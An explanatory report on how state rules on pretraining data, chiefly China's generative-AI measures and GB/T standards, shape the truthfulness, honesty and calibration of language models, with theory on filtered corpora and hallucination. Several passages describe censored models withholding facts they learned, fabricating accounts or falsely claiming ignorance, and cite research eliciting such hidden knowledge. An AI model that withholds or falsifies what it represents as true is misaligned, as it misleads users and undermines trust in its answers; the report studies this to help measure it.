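# How government rules on pretraining data affect the honesty of language models

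## How a state can reach a language model, and what honesty means for one

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its predictions are based on patterns in its training text, so a government that regulates that text can shape the model's answers to questions nobody has asked yet. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) describe China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which require providers to ensure that their training data is lawful and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Rules of this kind keep text that the government considers harmful or false out of the training data. Their effect on a model's honesty is hard to establish, partly because "honesty" covers several properties and partly because a state can change the same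 answer in other ways.

### How developers build a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect text from across the internet, clean it, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. The next stage, pretraining, is the largest. Over weeks or months, developers run an enormous number of examples through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions.

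Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it example answers to imitate, reward some outputs and penalise others, which teaches it how to answer, what to refuse and what tone to take. Finally, the developer builds a service around the model, with a chat window, perhaps web search, and often a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is the service built around the model GPT-5.

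### Four routes to one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened in Beijing in June 1989. According to *Police warn families of Tiananmen crackdown dead not to visit graves*, an Associated Press story (Moritsugu and Leung, 2026), the Chinese army advanced on pro-democracy protesters in Tiananmen Square, through crowds who tried to block its way, and hundreds of people died, possibly thousands. A government that doesn't want the chatbot to give this answer can change it in four places.

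A data filter removes documents from the corpus before pretraining, based on their source, keywords, a classifier's score or human review. If the filter catches every document that mentions the shooting, the base model learns nothing about it. Its answer will be either an admission of ignorance or a guess based on the remaining text, perhaps that students demonstrated for some weeks and then went home. If the filter misses a few references, the model might learn an incomplete version of the event from those.

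A state can have a similar effect without filtering training data, by shaping the text that developers collect. If censors have deleted the eyewitness accounts and state newspapers have repeatedly printed the official one, the model's most likely answer is that troops restored order. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left some kinds of information, such as information about protest, largely absent from Chinese digital text. A developer in California who collects Chinese-language pages gets the same gaps. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese.

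Post-training can change how a model answers without removing the facts it has learned. The developer rewards the model for declining a question or repeating the official line until it does so reliably. A user who asks about June 1989 then gets a polite change of subject or a false account. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese models whose weights anyone can download still occasionally give the true account.

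A filter on the running service is a separate program that inspects the question or the draft answer and, if either breaks a rule, substitutes an error or a stock message. The model itself is unchanged, and it may have generated a full and accurate account of the shooting that no user ever sees. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found censorship of single responses, whole conversations and user accounts. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, would suggest a new topic and then erase the earlier conversation from the chat history. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home avoids this route but not the others.

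### Truthfulness and honesty

Whether any of these answers is dishonest depends on a distinction that *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards on AI speech, put into symbols. For every statement *S*:

- Truthful: the system states *S* ⇒ *S* is true
- Honest: the system states *S* ⇒ the system believes *S*
- Undeluded: the system believes *S* ⇒ *S* is true

"Believes" here means "represents as true", and the definitions don't require a humanlike mind. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because its statements match its beliefs and its beliefs match the facts. A false statement therefore means that the system is dishonest, deluded, or both. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering models' internal states, similarly divides untruthful answers into capability failures and dishonesty.

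A data filter can break the link between belief and fact. The result is missing knowledge: the model never learned what happened, because the text was absent from training. Post-training can break the link between belief and statement, which produces withheld knowledge, facts that the model has learned but does not state when asked. For the question about June 1989 the possible combinations look like this:

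| What the model represents as true | Its answer | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killed hundreds of people | Soldiers killed hundreds of people | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody died (knowledge missing) | Nobody died | No | Yes |
| Soldiers killed hundreds of people (knowledge withheld) | Nobody died | No | No |
| Nobody died | Soldiers killed hundreds of people | Yes | No |

A developer could make a model give a true answer that contradicts its belief by drilling one correct sentence into a model whose other answers all imply the opposite. Missing knowledge matters more in practice, because a model that lacks the facts can pass an honesty test while it misinforms the user. *Truthful AI* anticipated that a system could meet a strict honesty requirement by believing the falsehood, and that a developer could induce that belief on purpose. A thorough data filter is one way to do so.

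Some authors use "honesty" more broadly. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) records definitions that include truthfulness, calibration and a model's knowledge of its own limits. A definition this broad would hide the difference between a model that lacks a fact and one that withholds it.

Applying the narrow sense of honesty requires evidence of what a model represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets this evidence by checking whether the model's answers are consistent. It asks a neutral question three times, adds two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter, and treats a stable answer as the model's belief. It then compares that belief with the answer the model gives under pressure to lie. Under state censorship, however, post-training may have made the official line the standard reply to neutral questions too. The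 check would then record that line as the model's belief, and researchers would mistake withheld knowledge for missing knowledge. Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal states instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

### Calibration

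Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, a share *p* of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is always 70 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but still wrong on three answers in ten.

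Now take a model that gives 100 answers at 80 percent confidence and gets 60 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error (ECE), averages such gaps over all confidence levels. The researcher sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

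where |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc(*B*ₘ) the share of them that are right, and conf(*B*ₘ) their average confidence. The 100 answers fill a single bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20.

An average like this can hide any damage a data rule does. Suppose those 100 answers are about censored subjects, and add 900 answers about ordinary subjects, also at 80 percent confidence, of which 720 are right. Now 780 of the 1,000 answers in the bin are right, and the ECE drops to 0.02, even though the model is as overconfident as before on the censored subjects. To see the effect, a researcher has to compute the ECE on those subjects alone.

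A model's confidence score can come from the probabilities it assigns to its words, the confidence it states when a user asks, or behaviour such as hedging or refusing (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). These signals can disagree within one model. Ordinary post-training also affects them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated in most of its tests, while *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training. Overconfidence in a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence against a rule on pretraining data.

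### Refusal, omission and fabrication

A censored answer can be a refusal, an omission or a fabrication. A refusal openly declines to address the question. An omission, which Noels and colleagues call soft censorship, addresses the question but leaves out key facts. A fabrication replaces the truth with a false statement. Asked about June 1989, a model might say that it cannot discuss the subject, describe weeks of student demonstrations but stop before the army arrives, or claim that the protests ended without any deaths.

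Pan and Xu collected real cases. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Some replies are harder to classify, such as one model's answer that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, as a democracy activist, which may be literally accurate but still misleads the reader.

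An open refusal is not necessarily dishonest, because it asserts nothing about the subject. *Truthful AI* allows systems to stay silent, and Ren and colleagues count evasion separately from lying. But a model that refuses by claiming to have no information about an event it can describe in other contexts makes a false statement about itself. A system that never states anything satisfies both the honesty and the truthfulness conditions, so an honesty score means little without the refusal rate.

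Omission is the hardest of these failures to measure. Ren and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark. Noels and colleagues count a missing detail as an omission when enough other models mention it, so the result depends on which models they choose, and a fact that most of those models leave out would never be counted.

The form of a failure gives some hint of the route that caused it. Noels and colleagues assume, reasonably but without testing it, that error messages and identical stock replies come from filters on the service, and that refusals in varied wording come from post-training. Fabrications are even harder to trace. Pan and Xu point out that a completely inaccurate answer can result from content filtering or from a model guessing where its training data was sparse, so the false biography of Liu Xiaobo alone doesn't show whether the model had ever learned the true one.

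### When the facts are in dispute

Measuring truthfulness and calibration requires reference answers, which are often disputed on subjects that governments restrict. A contested fact is a factual question on which a government's official account conflicts with independent evidence or other accounts, regardless of who is right.

Independent accounts of June 1989 contained serious errors. In *The Myth of Tiananmen*, Mathews (1998), a former Beijing bureau chief of *The Washington Post*, concluded that, on the available evidence, no one died inside Tiananmen Square on the night of the crackdown. American newspapers had for years described a slaughter of students there. One student leader claimed to have seen 200 students shot, but had left the square hours before the supposed event. Hundreds of people did die, most of them workers and passers-by, many on an avenue about a mile west of the square.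 Mathews reports that the Chinese government estimated more than 300 deaths and that Western estimates were somewhat higher.

"No one died in Tiananmen Square" may be true, but it is a seriously incomplete answer to a question about the killings in Beijing. A researcher who grades models on such events has to ask separately whether soldiers killed civilians, how many they killed, and where. *Truthful AI* warned that any official arbiter of truth for AI could be politically captured and used for propaganda or censorship. A rule that lets a government decide which training text is false makes the government that arbiter from the start.

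### The evidence and the attribution problem

Evidence on data rules comes in several kinds. The texts of the rules show what a government demanded, but not how developers responded. Researchers use theory to predict how removing text should change a model, and they test such predictions by comparing models trained on different corpora. Others trace censored and state-written text into the data that developers collect. Auditors question finished models from several countries in several languages. Some researchers search models' internal states for facts that a model has learned but does not state. Others test for spillover, meaning effects on subjects, tasks, languages or models that the rule did not target.

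Audits come closest to what users experience, but they are the hardest to interpret. When a Chinese chatbot declines a question about June 1989 and an American one answers it, the two may differ in corpus, post-training and service filter all at once. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not establish that regulation caused the gap. Regulators can also act through several routes at once. In a 2025 campaign that Pan and Xu describe, one Chinese company stopped using questionable data sources while others improved the software that blocks sensitive content.

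Researchers can exclude some of the routes from the comparison. Running downloaded weights avoids the service filter, and running a downloaded base model also avoids post-training. The data filter and the information environment remain, and both leave the same kind of gap in what the model learned. To tell them apart, researchers need either the corpus from before and after filtering, which commercial developers seldom publish, or a training run in which they control the text.

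## What the rules require of training data

Chinese regulators tell developers which sources they may collect text from, how large a keyword list their filters need and how many documents a person should check by hand. Most of the figures come from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on a much shorter 2023 regulation, which prohibits certain content but gives developers little guidance on how to handle it in training data.

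### From banned answers to banned training text

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to that public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits, among other things, "fake and harmful information" and content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect copyright and personal consent, and take effective measures to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the data.

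The two articles can conflict. An accurate report of a police shooting makes a corpus more truthful but may also harm the nation's image. The Interim Measures contain no rule on which demand takes priority. They also do not explicitly require removing everything on the Article 4 list before training.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published in February by the standards body National Technical Committee 260, expanded the five paragraphs of Article 4 into a list of 31 risks and required developers to filter out training text containing any of 29 of them. It also prohibited training on information that China blocks under its internet laws, including through the Great Firewall. The 2025 standard does not repeat that prohibition.

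### How a developer screens a corpus

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654, is based on the 2024 document. It applies its controls to each data source, which can be a domain name, a company that supplies data or an open-source dataset.

Suppose a developer wants to add a news website to its corpus. It first checks a random sample of the site's content for "illegal and unhealthy information", which means text containing any of the 29 risks. If such text makes up more than 5 percent of the content, the developer may not collect from the site. If the site passes, the developer collects the pages, takes another sample and applies the same limit. If the site fails this second check, the developer may not use it as training data.

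The standard sets no minimum sample size for either check, so the result can depend heavily on chance. If 6 percent of a site's pages are banned, the site would still pass a single check of 100 sampled pages more than four times in ten. A site at 4 percent would fail about one time in five.

The developer then has to filter all the data from the remaining sources. The standard mentions keywords, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) and manual spot checks, and allows other methods. According to its Appendix B, the keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries, and the developer should update it at least weekly. Each of eight risks under the heading of socialist core values needs at least 200 keywords, and each of nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so developers choose most of the list themselves. Two companies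 that follow the standard could remove quite different text, and a company's filter may change between January and June.

The last step is to test the filtered corpus, which must pass two tests. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass.

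These requirements differ in formal weight. The 5 percent limit and the duty to filter everything are in the main text of GB/T 45654. The size of the keyword library and the pass marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference", which gives methods for assessing compliance.

### What the limits remove and what they let through

If a developer's checks flag 6 percent of a source with one million pages, the source is over the limit, and the developer loses the 940,000 unflagged pages along with the 60,000 flagged ones. If the checks flagged only 4 percent, the developer could collect the source, filter out the 40,000 flagged pages and keep the other 960,000.

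A source-level rule therefore removes far more than the text it targets. Sites that often publish on Chinese politics are the most likely to be excluded, and their other pages may cover courts, public health or local business. A model trained without those sites has less evidence on these subjects too.

The main text of the standard calls for removing illegal and unhealthy information from all the data, but the final test is looser, so a developer can show compliance without having done so. A corpus can pass the hand check with up to 160 flagged items out of 4,000, or 4 percent. The machine check allows 2 percent, so a corpus of 100 million documents could pass that check with about 2 million flagged documents still in it.

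Some banned text will also go unnoticed. The machine check relies on the same kinds of tool as the filter, and if a developer uses the same keyword list for both, the check will miss any document the filter missed. Human reviewers might catch it, but they read very little of the data. If 300 of 100 million documents still mention a banned event, a hand check of 4,000 documents has about a 1 in 80 chance of including any of them.

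The rule excludes a broad range of sources but leaves some banned text in the corpus. A base model trained under it could still have learned a good deal about a forbidden event. Researchers therefore have to demonstrate missing knowledge for each fact, because they can't infer it from the rule alone.

### The categories that bear on truth

Many of the 29 risks have little to do with contested facts. They include age or sex discrimination, copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy, all of which other countries restrict in some form. Two of the risks listed under socialist core values matter more for truthfulness.

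One category in GB/T 45654 is content that endangers national security and interests or harms "the national image". The standard makes no exception for true statements, so even an accurate account of the killings in Beijing in June 1989 could fall under this category.

The other is "dissemination of false and harmful information". The standard doesn't define falsity, name anyone to judge it, or set a procedure for cases where the official account and the independent evidence disagree. A developer that wants state approval has an obvious reason to follow the official account. A further item covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, so the category can grow without a change to the standard.

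A third phrase, "mainstream perception", applies only to what the finished model produces. Under the standard, providers should bring generated content closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and reduce errors. The standard also lists content grossly inconsistent with either as a risk for sensitive services, such as medical and financial information. That risk is one of two that count for outputs but not for training data, so a developer doesn't have to delete a page merely because it contradicts the prevailing view. The requirement should make answers more truthful on most questions in medicine or physics, where the mainstream view is also the best-supported one, but it could make them less truthful on contested political facts.

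"Safety" in these documents can include political censorship. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft companion standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, has the same list of 29 risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft. According to the translation's introductory note, safety in the draft covers physical safety and disinformation, and also censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

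### Questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer

GB/T 45654 regulates the finished model as well as its data. Providers should build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model has to refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination. They should also build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse. This second bank has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

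Another bank, of at least 2,000 questions, tests whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. The pass marks for all the tests are in Appendix B:

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks | 2% of the sample |
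| Generated answers, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks | 100 in each check |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

A model that declined every question about Chinese history would fail on the must-answer bank, though a provider might prefer such a model because refusing carries little political risk. The main text of the standard permits refusal only for questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out prohibited content. The model must answer everything else, and its answers must not harm the national image. For a question near the boundary, a provider can meet both requirements with an answer that leaves out the damaging facts or repeats the official version. The rules thus create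 some pressure towards omission and fabrication, which are harder for a user to notice than a refusal. Audits can help show whether providers give in to that pressure, because they count how often Chinese models refuse and examine what they say when they answer.

Besides the question banks, the standard recommends further training on examples that people have labelled for safety. It also requires providers to scan what users type, warn them that repeated prohibited input can lead to suspension, and employ staff to monitor the service. The same document therefore covers data filtering, post-training and the running service.

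### The companion standard on training data

A second standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (GB/T 45652, 2025), took effect on the same day and covers only data for pretraining and fine-tuning (a form of post-training). It repeats the 5 percent limit, the duty to filter all data, and the 96 and 98 percent pass marks. It is stricter than the 2024 draft, which had no 5 percent limit and focused on identifying and recording risky content.

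Some of its additions require developers to build separate keyword libraries and classifiers for each language they use, and to check that translated text stays as "safe" as the original. A developer that complies can't filter its Chinese text and leave the English alone. But if its English filter is weaker, the model could learn facts from English pages that are missing from its Chinese training text. Differences between the model's answers in the two languages might then come partly from the filtering.

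Developers that use foreign data must also combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. GB/T 45654 contains a similar requirement, and CSET's translators note that the Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Neither standard gives a figure for the proportion. The requirement doesn't remove any data, but it ensures that some of the training text comes from an information environment that censors have already shaped. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the data rules from the effect of the surrounding media, because the rule affects the model by requiring text from that media.

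GB/T 45652 also calls for several sources for each type of data, with each source supplying at least 1 percent. "Source" presumably means a broad kind of source, since the assessment method gives websites, outside organisations and users as examples. If it meant a single domain name, the data for each language could come from no more than 100 websites.

The companion standard requires developers to assess the authenticity of their training data but gives no method or threshold. An assessor checks design documents and system logs to confirm that the developer did the assessment. The provisions on fine-tuning data are more specific. Developers must check it for erroneous knowledge, and if they train on AI-generated text, they need a procedure for finding false statements that could mislead the model. These are ordinary quality controls, and they could well improve a model's accuracy on subjects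 where the state has no preferred answer.

The standard requires developers to attach source information to each sample, including the web address for pages from the internet. They must also record which filtering methods they used on which data, and the results. A compliant company therefore has much of the evidence a researcher would need to isolate the effect of its filter, but the standard does not require it to publish the filtering records.

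### How a recommended standard becomes binding

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and a commercial catalogue entry lists *GB/T 45652-2025* (2025) as one. A company doesn't break the law simply by ignoring a recommended standard, but a separate procedure, known as filing, puts pressure on companies to follow this one.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This likely includes general-purpose chatbots. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports that providers must complete both steps before launch, and that 346 services had done so by March 2025. The Shanghai regulator penalised three applications that skipped the process.

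In its 2024 technical document, National Technical Committee 260 told providers to assess themselves against the standards, or hire someone to do it, and to submit the report when they filed. The report marked each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". A provider that failed a provision had to explain why. It could argue that another measure achieved the same effect, or describe how it planned to comply later. The company's legal representative had to sign the report, along with the people responsible for the overall assessment and for its legal part.

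The introduction to GB/T 45654 still presents the standard as support for filing, testing and evaluation. It works as a shared checklist for regulators and companies. A provider that wants approval has good reason to follow it, and will also have some room to negotiate if the 2024 practice continues. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given the intense competition and rapid release of new models in the country's AI industry.

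Regulators can legally check more than the paperwork. Under the Interim Measures, providers must explain the sources and types of their training data to inspectors on request. Penalties start with warnings and orders to correct the problem. If a provider refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April 2025. China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) translates the regulator's list of targets. One target was "lax management of training corpus", which included data that infringed copyright or privacy, data from illegal sources and "false, invalid, and untrue content crawled from the Internet". The regulator also criticised companies that failed to check their corpora regularly and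 remove illegal text.

Official results from the first phase reveal little about training data. Jiang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* that the authorities had removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts. These figures, like the one in the headline, count products and posts, so they do not show how many companies changed their training data.

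A year later, the regulator launched a four-month campaign to examine models' registration, their review mechanisms and the security of their training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). In July the regulator announced that it had taken down nine open-source datasets and more than 14,000 AI products. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), officials in Zhejiang province worked on the safety of training corpora, and DeepSeek added anomaly-detection software to its data collection.

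The regulator described DeepSeek's measure as protection against data poisoning, in which someone plants text in a corpus to manipulate the model. That purpose is narrower than political filtering. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by September the services Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had "tightened review of training and output content". This is the clearest official evidence that enforcement reached the data of well-known chatbots. But it comes from the regulator, and it doesn't specify what the companies removed or separate changes to training data from changes to outputs.

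Compliance still appears to be patchy. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security announced that more than 60 percent of the AI companies it had inspected that year had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data. The bureau did not name the companies or disclose how many it had inspected (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). A missing copyright licence might count as a problem, as a banned political text would. The figure is therefore a reason not to assume that a model released in China was trained on a corpus that met the standard, but it does not show how much prohibited text remained.

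Outsiders can rarely check a developer's data filtering for themselves. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine had results available by launch. Companies may have tested other models privately, but if they so rarely publish even a test score, researchers are unlikely to see what a filter removed from the training data.

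### The regulators' reasons

The stated aims combine consumer protection, industrial policy and political control. The Interim Measures start by listing their aims as the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. According to Digital Policy Alert, the 2025 campaign had similar aims, which were to standardise AI services, support orderly growth and protect legitimate rights.

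GB/T 45652 gives a technical reason for starting with the data. Its introduction says that training data is the foundation of generative AI and directly determines the quality and safety of what a model produces. This is plausible up to a point, since a model can hardly repeat a detailed claim it never encountered. But "directly determines" is too strong, and the regulators' own standard also relies on post-training and service filters.

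China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made the political case more openly in an article for the internet regulator's journal. The first warning quoted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) is that AI threatened the country's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He also accused hostile forces of using generative AI to fabricate political rumours and incite confrontation cheaply and on a large scale.

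Easily fabricated stories are a problem, and removing them from a corpus should make a model more truthful. But the same rules treat accurate reports that are embarrassing as the same kind of risk as false rumours, so a developer that follows the rules removes both.

### Rules in the European Union and the United States

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets disclosure, copyright and quality rules for training data, but does not list political content to remove. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. The Chinese standards do not require a public summary, although the summary required by the Act is far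 less detailed than a list of deleted documents.

In the United States, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets requirements for the outputs of language models but does not tell developers what text to train on. President Trump signed it in July 2025, and it covers only the models that federal agencies buy. Those models are to be truthful when users ask for facts, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and avoid favouring ideological "dogmas". The order also directs the White House budget office to let vendors meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing items such as system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) or evaluations.

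The order's idea of neutrality is open to dispute, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma. A federal buyer could press a vendor towards the government's view on a contested subject. The vendor might respond by changing the model's instructions, its post-training or even its corpus, and if it sells the same model to everyone, the change would also reach users outside the government. A company can decline a federal contract and still offer its model to the public, whereas a provider that declines to file a chatbot in China cannot lawfully offer it to the public there.

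## What theory predicts when text is removed

During pretraining, a model learns how often different statements occur in its training text. A data filter changes those frequencies before training begins. When a question has two competing answers, simple arithmetic is enough to predict what the model will learn.

### The filtered distribution

Let *P*(*x*) be the share of document *x* in the text a developer could collect, and let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the filter keeps it. The text that reaches the model then follows the distribution

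$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)\,s(x)}{\sum_{y} P(y)\,s(y)}$$

where the denominator rescales the shares so that they add up to one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe pretraining as maximum-likelihood estimation, which means adjusting the model to give its training text as high a probability as possible. This pulls the model towards the distribution the text came from, which is now *Q* rather than *P*. The same procedure tends to produce calibration, but again with respect to *Q*. A model can therefore be well calibrated on filtered text and badly calibrated about the world.

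Suppose 1,000 documents cover a disputed event, of which 700 contain account A and 300 contain account B. A filter removes 95 percent of the A documents and none of the B documents. This leaves 35 A documents and 300 B documents, so the share for A falls from 70 percent to about 10 percent. A model that reproduces these shares will give account B about nine times in ten.

The odds of A against B after filtering are the old odds multiplied by *s*(A)/*s*(B), here 7/3 × 0.05, or about 0.12. Only the ratio of the two survival rates affects the result, so a filter that removed 95 percent of both kinds of document would still leave 70 percent for A (35 documents against 15). A filter that removes only A documents puts B in the majority once it has removed just over 57 percent of them.

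One event can't show what happens to calibration, because the share of documents that state an account is not the probability that the account is true. Suppose there are many disputed events with the same 700 to 300 split, and the majority account is true for 70 percent of them. A model trained on all the documents would be 70 percent confident in the majority account and right 70 percent of the time. If the filter removes 95 percent of the documents that state the majority account of each event, the model becomes about 90 percent confident in the minority account, which is true for only 30 percent of the events, so it is overconfident by about 60 percentage points. A test on held-out documents from the filtered corpus would not detect this, because about nine in ten of those documents state the minority account.

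The formula also shows why it is hard to attribute missing text to censors or to the developer. Suppose censors had deleted 80 percent of the A documents before the developer collected anything, and the developer's filter then removed 75 percent of the rest. The survival rate is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, the same as before, so the trained model is also the same. A researcher who has only the finished base model can at best estimate the product of the two survival rates.

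### Whether training favours the truth anyway

These predictions assume that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text. They would be too pessimistic if training favoured true statements, perhaps because true statements are more consistent with one another than false ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared with both a correct and an incorrect solution.

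When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights assigned 59 percent of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50 percent expected from frequency matching alone. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, this advantage disappeared at every model size, and the outcome depended on how often each version appeared in the corpus. The model preferred the false version in 72 percent of comparisons when that version appeared in 60 percent of the corpus, and in 90 percent of comparisons when it appeared in 80 percent.

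An official account that state outlets repeat in the same form resembles a consistent false rule more than random errors. The evidence is limited, though, because the largest models had only about 3 billion weights, most of the text was mathematics, and the truth did gain some advantage over one consistent false rule of a different design. A historical event also leaves traces in many kinds of text, such as hospital records and memoirs, which a large model might be able to use. But it would be unwise to count on training to undo a one-sided filter.

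### Facts that appear only once

Cutting text equally from both accounts keeps their balance but leaves less text supporting each detail. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connects this thin support to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models generate.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from a rule. It uses an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If 10 percent of the statements in a large sample concern facts that appear nowhere else in it, then about 10 percent of further statements from the same source will concern facts that were not in the sample. A calibrated model has to leave roughly that much probability for facts it has never seen. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Since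 a model's output can't depend on answers it never saw, the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) treats those answers as if they were drawn at random after training.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their setting, with at least 99 percent probability,

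$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and *N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*, and *δ* measures miscalibration. A birthday question has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about half a percentage point.

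Suppose a corpus contains 2,000 statements about restricted subjects, and 200 of them are singletons, meaning facts that appear only once. The singleton rate is 10 percent, so the theory predicts a hallucination rate of at least about 10 percent. A filter then removes 1,400 of the statements, including 140 of the singletons. The removal also reduces 210 other facts from three or four mentions to one. The filtered corpus has 270 singletons among 600 statements, so the predicted minimum rises to about 45 percent.

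These small numbers only illustrate the proportions. With 2,000 examples, the third term of the bound exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. In a corpus a million times as large with the same proportions, the term is below 0.01 both before and after filtering.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination changed as theory predicted when they varied the novelty of the training set. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately miscalibrating a model, so that it concentrates probability on facts it has learned well, reduces hallucination.

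### The limits of the singleton bound

The original proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one fact, and that everything in them is true. It also assumes that falsehoods far outnumber facts and that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The guarantee is weaker when these assumptions are relaxed. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the guarantee becomes vacuous once the corpus exceeds a size set by the number of unseen statements.

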